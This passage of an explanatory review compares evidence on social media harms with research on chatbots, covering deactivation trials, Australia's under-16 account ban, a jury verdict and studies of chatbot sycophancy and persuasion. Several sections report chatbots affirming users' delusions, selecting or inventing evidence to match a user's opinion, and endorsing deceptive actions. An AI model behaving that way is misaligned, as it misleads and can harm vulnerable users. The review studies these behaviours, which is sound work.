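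Haidt and Twenge also point to surveys in which heavy users are more depressed. *How social media was impacting the mental health of young Aussies*, a briefing from the Australian Science Media Centre (AusSMC), describes a recent example. Researchers followed almost 1,200 Melbourne students for ten years from 2012 and found about six additional cases of depression or poor well-being per 100 adolescents with high use. The link was strongest at ages 12 to 13. Nandi Vijayakumar, who led the study, said there might be six fewer cases per 100 if adolescents cut their use from over two hours a day to under one. That follows only if the researchers accounted for every important difference between heavy and light users.

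Sceptics doubt that anyone has shown that social media harms adolescents' mental health. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents' use of technology, argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that young people who already have mental health problems use these platforms more, or differently, which would produce an association through selection and reverse causation. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski argued in 2019 that the association between digital technology use and well-being is tiny. In surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, they found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

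Orben and Przybylski's figure is a good argument against blaming social media for most teenage distress, but a harm that is small by their measure can still affect many thousands of people. Suppose half of a country's teenagers use social media heavily, and 12 percent of the heavy users are depressed compared with 8 percent of the others. Heavy use then explains only about 0.4 percent of the variation in depression, because most depressed teenagers are depressed for other reasons and most heavy users are not depressed. Yet heavy users are one and a half times as likely to be depressed, and if their use caused the difference, it would account for a fifth of all cases.

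A weak association does not rule out a large effect either, since selection can hide harm as well as create the appearance of it. When Allcott and colleagues applied the standard survey methods to their own participants, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This weakens the arguments on both sides of the debate, because each relies heavily on surveys.

They disagree about the experiments too. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had combined trials lasting a day or so with trials lasting several weeks, and that the longer ones tended to show a benefit from quitting. I think they are partly right. Someone who gives up a habit for a day may mainly feel its absence, so an average of that result and the result of a month's break is hard to interpret. But choosing which trials to keep after seeing their results can bias the conclusion.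 The 2020 trial avoids both problems. Its effects on adults were small, which supports the sceptics, but they were in the direction Haidt claims.

### Harm that works through a peer group

Haidt has a better argument against relying on these trials. If social media harms teenagers by changing how a whole school socializes, a girl who quits alone is still affected, because her friends still make their weekend plans online and she no longer hears about them.

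A trial that assigns individuals to quit or keep using an app measures the effect of one person's use while everyone else keeps using it. It cannot measure the app's effect on the group, so its results can mislead badly. In a hypothetical school, students average 7 on a ten-point scale of well-being if nobody uses a certain app and 6 if everybody does, while a student who abstains when everyone else uses it scores 5.5. Researchers who pay a few students to quit will find that quitting lowers their well-being by half a point, and may conclude that the app is good for students. Yet if the app disappeared, average well-being would rise by a full point.

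Braghieri and colleagues studied whole colleges, so their estimate includes such effects. It is somewhat larger than the estimate for quitting Facebook in 2020 (0.085 against 0.060), as Haidt's argument would predict. But the two studies asked different questions of people of different ages, more than 15 years apart, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The studies also differ in duration. Five extra weeks away from a platform may not undo the effects of years of use, whereas the rollout study could estimate effects after up to two and a half years of access to Facebook.

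So Haidt is right that short trials of individuals could miss a large harm, but that does not show that such a harm exists. These trials would also miss good peer effects, for instance if a platform helps a shy teenager's friends organize activities that include them. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change access for whole schools or towns and leave it unchanged in others.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

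Since 10 December 2025, an Australian law has required ten large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. If harm works through peer groups, a nationwide change like this should reveal it, provided that children actually leave the platforms.

Few children had stopped using the restricted platforms three months after Australia's law took effect. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before and after the law took effect. The share who had an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who used one fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, since children can watch a lot without an account or borrow someone else's. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

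Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change. This is almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful. Even if quitting improved a child's well-being by half a standard deviation, about eight times the effect in the Facebook trial, the average would rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations if 4.4 percent of children quit and nothing else changed. A survey of this size could not detect so small a rise. eSafety also had no comparison group, so a seasonal change could have hidden any real one. For example, the children did more homework at the second survey, probably because the first had extended into the summer holidays.

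Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, did have a comparison group. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Adolescents a few months short of 16 differ little from those a few months past it, except that the law covers only the younger ones, so a jump in social media use at that age would be evidence of the law's effect. The researchers found no clear jump in daily use. However, only 87 of the 408 adolescents who completed the study were close enough to their sixteenth birthday for that comparison. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result is consistent with a large increase, a large decrease or no change.

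The effect looks larger in their raw figures. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 to 15, while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. A simple difference-in-differences gives (69 − 78) − (89 − 80) = −18 percentage points. But half of that comes from an unexplained rise among about 100 older teenagers, and it is doubtful that the younger group's use would have risen in the same way without the law. Comparing the two age groups would also miss part of any peer effect, since 15-year-olds and 16-year-olds share classrooms and friends.

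The clearest early change was in children's beliefs about their peers. The share who said that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. The benefit Haidt expects requires such a change in beliefs, though eSafety notes that publicity about the law could have caused this one. Barnes and colleagues planned another survey for December 2026, and the official evaluation will run until late 2027. Neither can show much about mental health unless far more children stop using the platforms.

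### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known publicly as Kaley. She had used social media compulsively since early childhood, and the jurors blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the verdict was the first of its kind and that thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

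The jurors had to decide whether the companies had acted carelessly and whether that carelessness had been a substantial factor in Kaley's illness. In a California civil case, only nine of the twelve jurors need to agree, and they need only think the claim more likely true than not. The claim concerned how the companies had designed their products and what they had failed to warn about. The jurors therefore had to infer from testimony and documents how Kaley would have fared with different designs or proper warnings, rather than without social media altogether.

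Unlike a causal estimate, the verdict does not give the size of an effect in a defined population or a range of uncertainty. The $6 million measures compensation and punishment, not how much depression social media causes. Lawyers pick strong cases to bring first, so the plaintiffs who reach a jury are not typical users. The jury may well have been right about Kaley even if the average effect of Instagram is close to zero. For the same reason, a win for Meta would not have shown that its products were safe.

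### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot researchers can borrow methods from the deactivation trials. They can pay people to stop using chatbots, have the comparison group stop briefly too, and track phone use to see what replaces the chatbot. If the average effect on mood is as small as it was for Facebook, they will probably need thousands of participants, far more than most early chatbot trials have had.

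The college rollout is harder to copy for chatbots because ChatGPT became available to the public in many countries at once rather than campus by campus. Researchers therefore have to look for other variation in access, such as outages and local bans. Restrictions on chatbots for minors could provide some, but Australia's experience suggests that researchers should first measure whether minors have stopped using them.

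Peer effects probably matter less for chatbots than for feeds, because a feed is worth little to someone whose friends have all left, while a chatbot works just as well if nobody nearby uses it. A trial that assigns individuals should therefore capture more of a chatbot's effect than of Instagram's. It would still miss some effects on others, for example if a teenager confides in a chatbot and her friends lose a confidante.

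The treatment is also less uniform in a chatbot trial. People assigned to Instagram see different posts, but those posts exist whether or not they open the app, whereas people assigned to a chatbot help to write what they read. One person may spend a month discussing recipes and another discussing a growing conviction that strangers are watching the house, and a trial would count both as having received the same treatment. If chatbots do serious harm in only a few such conversations, measuring the average effect on mood, as the social media trials did well, could miss almost all of it.

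## What interactivity means and how replies could make a harm worse

Many critics think a chatbot's replies make it more dangerous than a television series or a social media feed. This is hard to test because chatbots differ from older media in several other ways. They tend to agree with users, they sound like people, they are always available, and many store facts about the user.

### Interactivity and the features that come with it

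Interactivity means that each message depends on the user's last one and on the exchange so far. Researchers call this dependence contingency. The definition follows the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli, who in 1988 ranked exchanges by how responsive they are. In the least responsive, both sides send messages but neither has to take account of the other's. In a reactive exchange, each message answers the one before it, as when a ticket machine shows the fare for the destination a customer enters. In a fully interactive exchange, a message also reflects how the earlier ones related to each other, as when a travel agent suggests a later train because the customer complained about mornings ten minutes ago.

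Most features that accompany interactivity in a chatbot can also occur without it. A shop can personalize a leaflet with the customer's name, a recorded announcement can have a warm voice and use the word "I", and a book on a bedside table is available all night. Memory is easier to confuse with interactivity, because a chatbot needs a record of the current conversation to be fully interactive, but it does not need to keep anything after that conversation ends. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people felt increasingly understood by chatbots that retained nothing from earlier sessions.

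Sycophancy is harder to separate from interactivity. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The message in a greeting card can have an obsequious and excited tone, but it can't express agreement with an opinion the reader hasn't yet expressed. Uncritical agreement therefore requires at least one contingent reply. Interactivity doesn't require agreement, though, since a tutor who corrects every mistake is fully interactive without being sycophantic.

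Some older media have a few of these features and lack the rest:

| Medium | Responds to the user's own words | Uses the earlier exchange | Personalized | Seems human | Available at any hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to an advice column | Once | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choose-your-own-adventure book | No, only to set choices | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked feed | No, mainly to behaviour | Past behaviour | Yes | Through other people's posts | Yes |
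| ELIZA | Yes | Barely | No | Somewhat | No |
| Television presenter | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Present-day chatbot | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |

An advice columnist writes for one particular reader but rarely learns how that reader took the advice, so the exchange stops before later replies can build on earlier ones. The column is a passive medium for everyone else who reads it. The adventure book depends on the reader's choices, but its author wrote every page in advance. A reader with a strange idea cannot get a response to it from the book or from a ranked feed.

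ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, comes closer to a modern chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program detected key words in what people typed and used them to phrase open-ended questions. ELIZA had no information about its users and did not flatter them. Still, even replies that depend this little on what a person types can be enough for someone to confide in a machine. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used the program.

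In 1956, the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television viewers came to feel that they knew hosts who looked into the camera, chatted and paused as if for an answer. They called this para-social interaction. The bond was one-sided, because nothing the viewer said could reach the host. Since people can grow attached to someone who never replies, a user's attachment to a chatbot is not in itself evidence that interactivity matters. Replies might still deepen the bond by making the user feel listened to.

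### The feedback argument

The main argument that replies make harm worse concerns beliefs, especially delusions. It has five steps:

1. The user voices a belief, for example that colleagues are deliberately excluding them.
2. The chatbot affirms the belief and elaborates it with reasons or details.
3. The user becomes more convinced.
4. The user's next message expresses the belief more strongly, which gives the chatbot more to affirm.
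5. The user talks less to people who might disagree, or trusts them less, so correction from outside falls away.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, treat folie à deux as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share. They propose an "amplification spiral" that combines three tendencies of chatbots: mirroring the user's wording, building new content out of the user's ideas and history, and validating what the user says. The first two are forms of contingency that could occur without flattery, so a chatbot that never praised its user could still turn a vague suspicion into a detailed story.

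A broadcast can convince people and turn them against their neighbours, as Rwandan radio probably did, but it cannot grow more extreme because one listener has. According to the feedback argument, interactivity makes this possible, so a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies can make each other more extreme. This requires each to influence the other strongly enough. The belief may fade if the chatbot disagrees, the user is unmoved by its replies, or a friend dismisses the idea.

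### An illustration in numbers

A toy model shows how strong the links have to be. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real medium. Let *c* be a person's conviction, from 0 for none to 1 for certainty. Between one message and the next, conviction decays by a share *d*, as the person gets distracted or hears other views. A fixed message, such as a slogan on the radio, adds the same amount *m* each time:

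next *c* = (1 − *d*)*c* + *m*

Conviction stops changing at *c* = *m*/*d*, where decay cancels the addition. If *m* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.2, conviction levels off at 0.5, no matter how many more times the person hears the slogan.

An affirming reply instead adds an amount proportional to the conviction that the user has just shown, *kc*:

next *c* = (1 − *d* + *k*)*c*

If *k* is 0.3, conviction grows by 10 percent a turn and doubles in about seven turns. If *k* is 0.1, conviction shrinks by 10 percent a turn, even though the chatbot affirms the belief every time. Affirmation produces a spiral only if it adds more conviction than everything else in the person's life removes. The table shows all three cases for someone whose conviction starts at 0.1.

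| Turn | Fixed message | Reply with *k* = 0.3 | Reply with *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The slogan stays ahead of the chatbot through turn 16. A researcher who stopped after ten turns would conclude that the slogan was more dangerous, so short experiments could miss a real spiral.

By turn 25 the model's growing conviction exceeds 1, which is impossible. If each message instead closes only part of the remaining distance to certainty, *m* becomes *m*(1 − *c*) and *kc* becomes *kc*(1 − *c*). With these numbers, conviction happens to settle at one third for both the slogan and the stronger reply, so the endless growth came from leaving out a ceiling. The model also cannot explain a delusion that starts from nothing, because a proportional reply to zero conviction adds zero. And it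 measures decay in turns, but doubt probably returns with sleep and company, and a hundred turns in one night might leave very little time for that.

*d* can also change. If *k* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.2, a belief fades. If the user then stops seeing friends and *d* falls to 0.1, the same replies make the belief grow. But isolation also strengthens the effect of passive media. In the original model, the same fall in *d* raises the level that the slogan reaches from 0.5 to 1.

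### Spirals in a perfectly rational user

Even a user who reasons well can end up in a spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who weighs evidence perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it, and the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence. Evidence for a claim is 60 percent likely if the claim is true and 40 percent likely if it is false, so each piece multiplies the odds of that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

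An impartial chatbot reports a randomly chosen fact truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, it happened in half the conversations, and in the other half the user became just as sure of the truth.

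To isolate the effect of contingency, the researchers added a chatbot that invented evidence at random and ignored the user's opinion. At every level of invention, it caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one. When the chatbots always invent evidence, the user needs 12 more pieces for the false claim than against it to become 99 percent sure, because 1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 130. Random evidence reaches that lead within 100 rounds about 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for evidence that follows the user's opinion.

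This does not make an adaptive medium worse than a passive one in general. A broadcaster who always invented evidence for the same false claim would convince every such user in 12 rounds. With contingent replies, however, nobody has to choose the falsehood. The simulated chatbot only agrees with each remark, and users become certain of whatever they happened to favour early on.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) derives a similar result mathematically. It assumes that the chatbot draws its examples from the user's current guess and that the user treats them as independent evidence. Users' average belief then stays the same, but each user grows more certain. Suppose 100 people each think explanation A is 70 percent likely and B 30 percent. After long conversations, about 70 will be almost certain of A and 30 almost certain of B, whichever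 is true, so a survey of the average belief would find no change.

Obvious remedies help less than one might expect. When Chandra and colleagues restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts, spirals became rarer but did not stop, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Telling the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly, because the user soon saw through extreme sycophancy but had more trouble detecting a moderate amount. Real people may do worse. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study with 2,800 participants, people discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns, and some of them saw a banner warning about sycophancy. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

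These models show that a spiral is possible, but not how often one occurs. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and never gets bored, and we would need evidence from real conversations to know whether they resemble this.

### How chatbots answer a troubled user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. But most users are not delusional, and a chatbot that sides with someone in a quarrel might still question a claim about secret surveillance. Researchers have used simulated patients to test how chatbots respond to delusional claims, because it would be unethical to expose ill people to a chatbot that might harm them.

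The most detailed audit is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its system, SIM-VAIL, used one language model to play the patient and another to score the chatbot's replies. Each simulated patient had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking agreement or permission for something risky. The simulated patients held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine commercial chatbots. Replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply when the patient had signs of mania or psychosis. Simulated users without a vulnerability got safer replies.

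Part of that rise comes from the study's design, because the researchers had instructed the patients to steer the chatbot toward a safety failure. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced the patient's previous message with a calmer one, and generated the reply again. The new reply was much less concerning than one generated from the original message. When they instead replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, its replies stayed less concerning for the next five turns. The chatbots were therefore reacting both to the user's tone and to their own earlier replies, which must be true for the feedback argument to hold.

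How serious the problem was depended heavily on the product, so being able to reply does not inevitably lead a chatbot to agree with a delusion. On a scale from 1 to 10, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1.0 for concerning behaviour, or 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced the Anthropic models as patient and judge. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, although xAI's were an exception.

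*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found less sign of steady escalation. It turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios in which a user gradually deteriorates, then tested four models on them and had a fifth judge each reply. The fifth model rated 53 percent of replies as improving the situation, 37 percent as worsening it and 10 percent as neutral. On average, 87 percent of GPT-5's replies were helpful, compared with 26 percent for Euryale, a model popular for role-playing. Replies mostly got better as the crisis became more explicit, except at the most extreme stage, which occurred only in the homicide scenarios. The models had more trouble with early, ambiguous signs of distress.

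The MIT team wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the chatbot's replies could not calm or upset the simulated user. The study therefore covers only the chatbot's side of the interaction. SIM-VAIL's patients did react, but they were language models following instructions. Both audits measure what chatbots write, not what a person would do after reading it. The 27 clinicians who rated replies from SIM-VAIL did not agree closely. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge.

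### Whether affirmation makes people more certain

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people, in an experiment that comes close to isolating contingency. A chatbot gave participants sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6, and they had to work out the rule the sets followed. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

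One group got examples from a list fixed in advance, regardless of their guesses. Their confidence fell by 56.8 points on average, and 29.5 percent of them found the rule. For another group, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the examples without being given special instructions. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points, and only 5.9 percent found the rule. In the fixed-list group, 16 percent gave no final rating, far more than in some other groups. This cannot explain the gap, because the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points if all of those people had kept their original confidence.

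The result points to a risk from selective evidence more than from conversation. A third group used a chatbot that chose examples to contradict each person's guess, and their confidence fell by 20.6 points. Those replies were just as contingent as the ones that confirmed people's guesses. The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly, and most of the gap between it and the fixed list arose because only the list surprised people.

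The comparison also matters when interpreting many sycophancy experiments. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people and found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. The only chatbots that sometimes changed attitudes were those the researchers had set up to be more sycophantic or to push back.

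Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the effect appeared both in live chats and when people only read a reply, so it does not depend on a continuing conversation. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may explain the effect.

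In the reading experiments, though, the comparison chatbot had instructions to criticize the user politely, so the criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people humbler. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the studies do not contradict each other, but the harm may be smaller when the comparison is with a neutral chatbot.

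Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the feedback argument because they included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 about matters such as investing, sharing money and estimating taxes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after a chat of about three minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent had expected the gap to grow.

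The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot brought up things people had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version pulled people back less, but even it did not push them further apart than no chat. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, although many had moved away from their original position. A rise in confidence therefore does not prove that someone has become more attached to an original belief.

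This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbot advice generally entrenches people's views. It is weaker evidence about delusions, because few people have much at stake in a tax estimate and the conversations lasted at most four minutes. Someone who relies on a chatbot as their only source on a secret conspiracy is closer to a player in the number game, where the chatbot controls all the evidence.

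### Whether the loop closes

Researchers know least about whether people return with a stronger version of the belief. Dohnány and colleagues found such a pattern in 300 simulated conversations that began with a user wondering why colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The more paranoid a message from either side was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides, and the researchers had given the simulated user a level of paranoia and the chatbot a persona, in some cases one that reinforced paranoia. The result shows that language models can influence how paranoid each other's messages are, but Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited evidence about human thinking.

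In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one, and certainty did not rise over the three weeks. This counts against a general tendency for certainty to spiral. But participants could switch topics, and the chatbot started each conversation afresh, so any single belief had little chance to strengthen.

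The same trial tested whether users lose correction from other people. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. The trial found no withdrawal from other people, but the change in attitude it found might lead to withdrawal over a longer period.

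Reverse causation is possible here too. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe a loop much like the one above in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, but consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens the illness.

### Replies that correct, calm or refer

Each step of the feedback argument has a benign counterpart. A chatbot can ask what else might explain the missed lunch, suggest some sleep or give the number of a crisis line. Unlike a leaflet, it can also respond to the particular reason a person gives for their fear. Replies like these make *k* negative in the toy model. If *k* is −0.1 and *d* is 0.2, conviction falls by 30 percent a turn and halves in about two turns. Some of the SIM-VAIL conversations followed a similar course, with replies that became concerning and then improved.

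Correction works only if the user continues the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues point out that someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation, which is much easier than replacing a sceptical friend. Users' preferences might therefore favour the affirming loop over the correcting one. The evidence on those preferences is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

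## Experiments that compare taking part with reading or watching

The strictest way to isolate interactivity is the comparison described at the start, in which one person talks to a chatbot and another reads the transcript. Researchers call this a yoked control. They randomly assign people either to take part or only to read or watch, and they can show the transcript at the same speed the talker saw it.

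Talking to a chatbot can look more persuasive than reading the transcript simply because the transcript fits the talker better. In an invented example, statistics work better on half of all people and stories work better on the other half. The right kind of argument moves a belief by 10 points and the wrong kind by 2, and the chatbot quickly switches to the kind that works on the person it is talking to. Talkers move by 10 points, while readers get the right kind only half the time and move by 6 on average. The experiment shows a 4-point advantage for talking, even though the act of talking did nothing. Researchers can shrink this gap by pairing each talker with a reader who holds the same belief for similar reasons, or by adding a group that reads a text written in advance for each reader.

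### Playing and watching violent games

Before chatbots, critics often said that video games were worse than films because they were interactive. A player chooses to attack and earns points for it, while someone watching a violent film only sees another person do it. California made this argument to the US Supreme Court in defense of its ban on selling violent games to minors. The Court struck down the ban in 2011. The majority answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding how stories turned out since at least 1969.

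Few researchers have tested the argument directly. In a 2008 experiment, Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken randomly assigned 57 children aged 10 to 13 to play a violent game, watch the same game or play a non-violent one. The children then had a free-play session at school, and their peers reported who had behaved aggressively. Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had only watched it, while girls showed no such difference.

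That fits the critics' argument, but each group contained only about ten boys. By the rule of thumb given earlier for the deactivation trials, 16/*d*² people per group, a comparison that small can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. If a study this small finds an effect, it probably overestimates its size. Playing also differs from watching in ways unrelated to violence; for example, losing can frustrate a player.

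Most research on games compares violent games with non-violent ones. Both are interactive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactivity. Whether violent games increase aggression is also disputed. In 2010, Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled studies with more than 130,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and teenagers in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.06. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation they account for, about 4 percent for Anderson's and less than half a percent for Ferguson's. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and concluded that the estimates from experiments were inflated because null results had gone unpublished.

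Researchers also disagreed about how to measure aggression. Psychologists can't let participants hit each other, so many use a contest in which the winner of each round blasts the loser with noise, and count louder or longer blasts as aggression. The psychologist Malte Elson found that about 130 publications used more than 150 ways of turning those blasts into a score. A researcher who can choose among so many scores after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that shows an effect.

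Preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, have been less favourable to the claim. Hilgard's team had 275 male students play a shooting game modified to be more or less violent, and the violence did not affect how aggressively the students behaved afterwards. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers and found no link between violent games and aggression as reported by the teenagers' carers. Simone Kühn and colleagues had 77 adults play a violent game, a peaceful game or no game for two months, and found no increase in aggression.

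Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, are consistent with a small effect. Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 of them in 2018 and found that playing violent video games predicted slightly more physical aggression later, with a standardized effect of about 0.08. Aaron Drummond and colleagues pooled 28 in 2020 and found an effect of about 0.06, with smaller effects in the better studies. The harm was therefore probably small or absent, though critics argued for decades that interactivity magnified it.

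### Talking to a chatbot or reading what it wrote

Researchers who study political persuasion have run the closest equivalent experiments with chatbots. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest, which involved 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model.

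A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. Hackenburg's team reports these advantages as 41 and 52 percent, respectively, although 2.9 is about 48 percent of 6.1. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

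*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found almost no advantage for conversation in two US experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view, either in a single message or over six turns. Opinions generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and a generic message did about as well as a conversation or a message tailored to the reader's background. A fourth group had a "motivational interview", in which the chatbot drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds and offered no new arguments. This was often the least persuasive approach, although it should have benefited most from interactivity.

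*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) matched the arguments more explicitly. Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, wrote a list of arguments for moderate views on immigration and tested it on three groups of about 280 Americans each. One group read the list, another talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that had the same list, and the third talked to a person who could use it. All three groups moved towards the middle, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The group that read the list moved the most, though people enjoyed the chatbot more and felt that it addressed their concerns better.

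*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found little difference, in an experiment with 200 Hebrew speakers. Participants answered five policy questions, then either chatted on Telegram or read one paragraph per question. People who chatted with a bot changed 19.2 percent of their answers, compared with 18.4 percent for people who read a bot's paragraphs. But each group had only 50 people. No group answered the questions twice without chatting or reading in between, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

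*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched content across formats most closely. Everyone got the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport, in an essay, a chat or a text-based game. Software kept the chats and games going until all five facts had appeared. Afterwards, 79 percent of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent of essay readers and 14 percent of players. The game was as interactive as the chat, so taking part was not enough to produce the difference.

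Only 43 people took part, so these percentages describe very small groups, and 79 percent is 11 of 14 people. They are also based on people's own impressions of how they had changed, which can be inaccurate. Players thought they had learned less than the readers did, but scored higher in a quiz the next day. An experience can also feel persuasive or instructive without having much effect.

### Why the results differ

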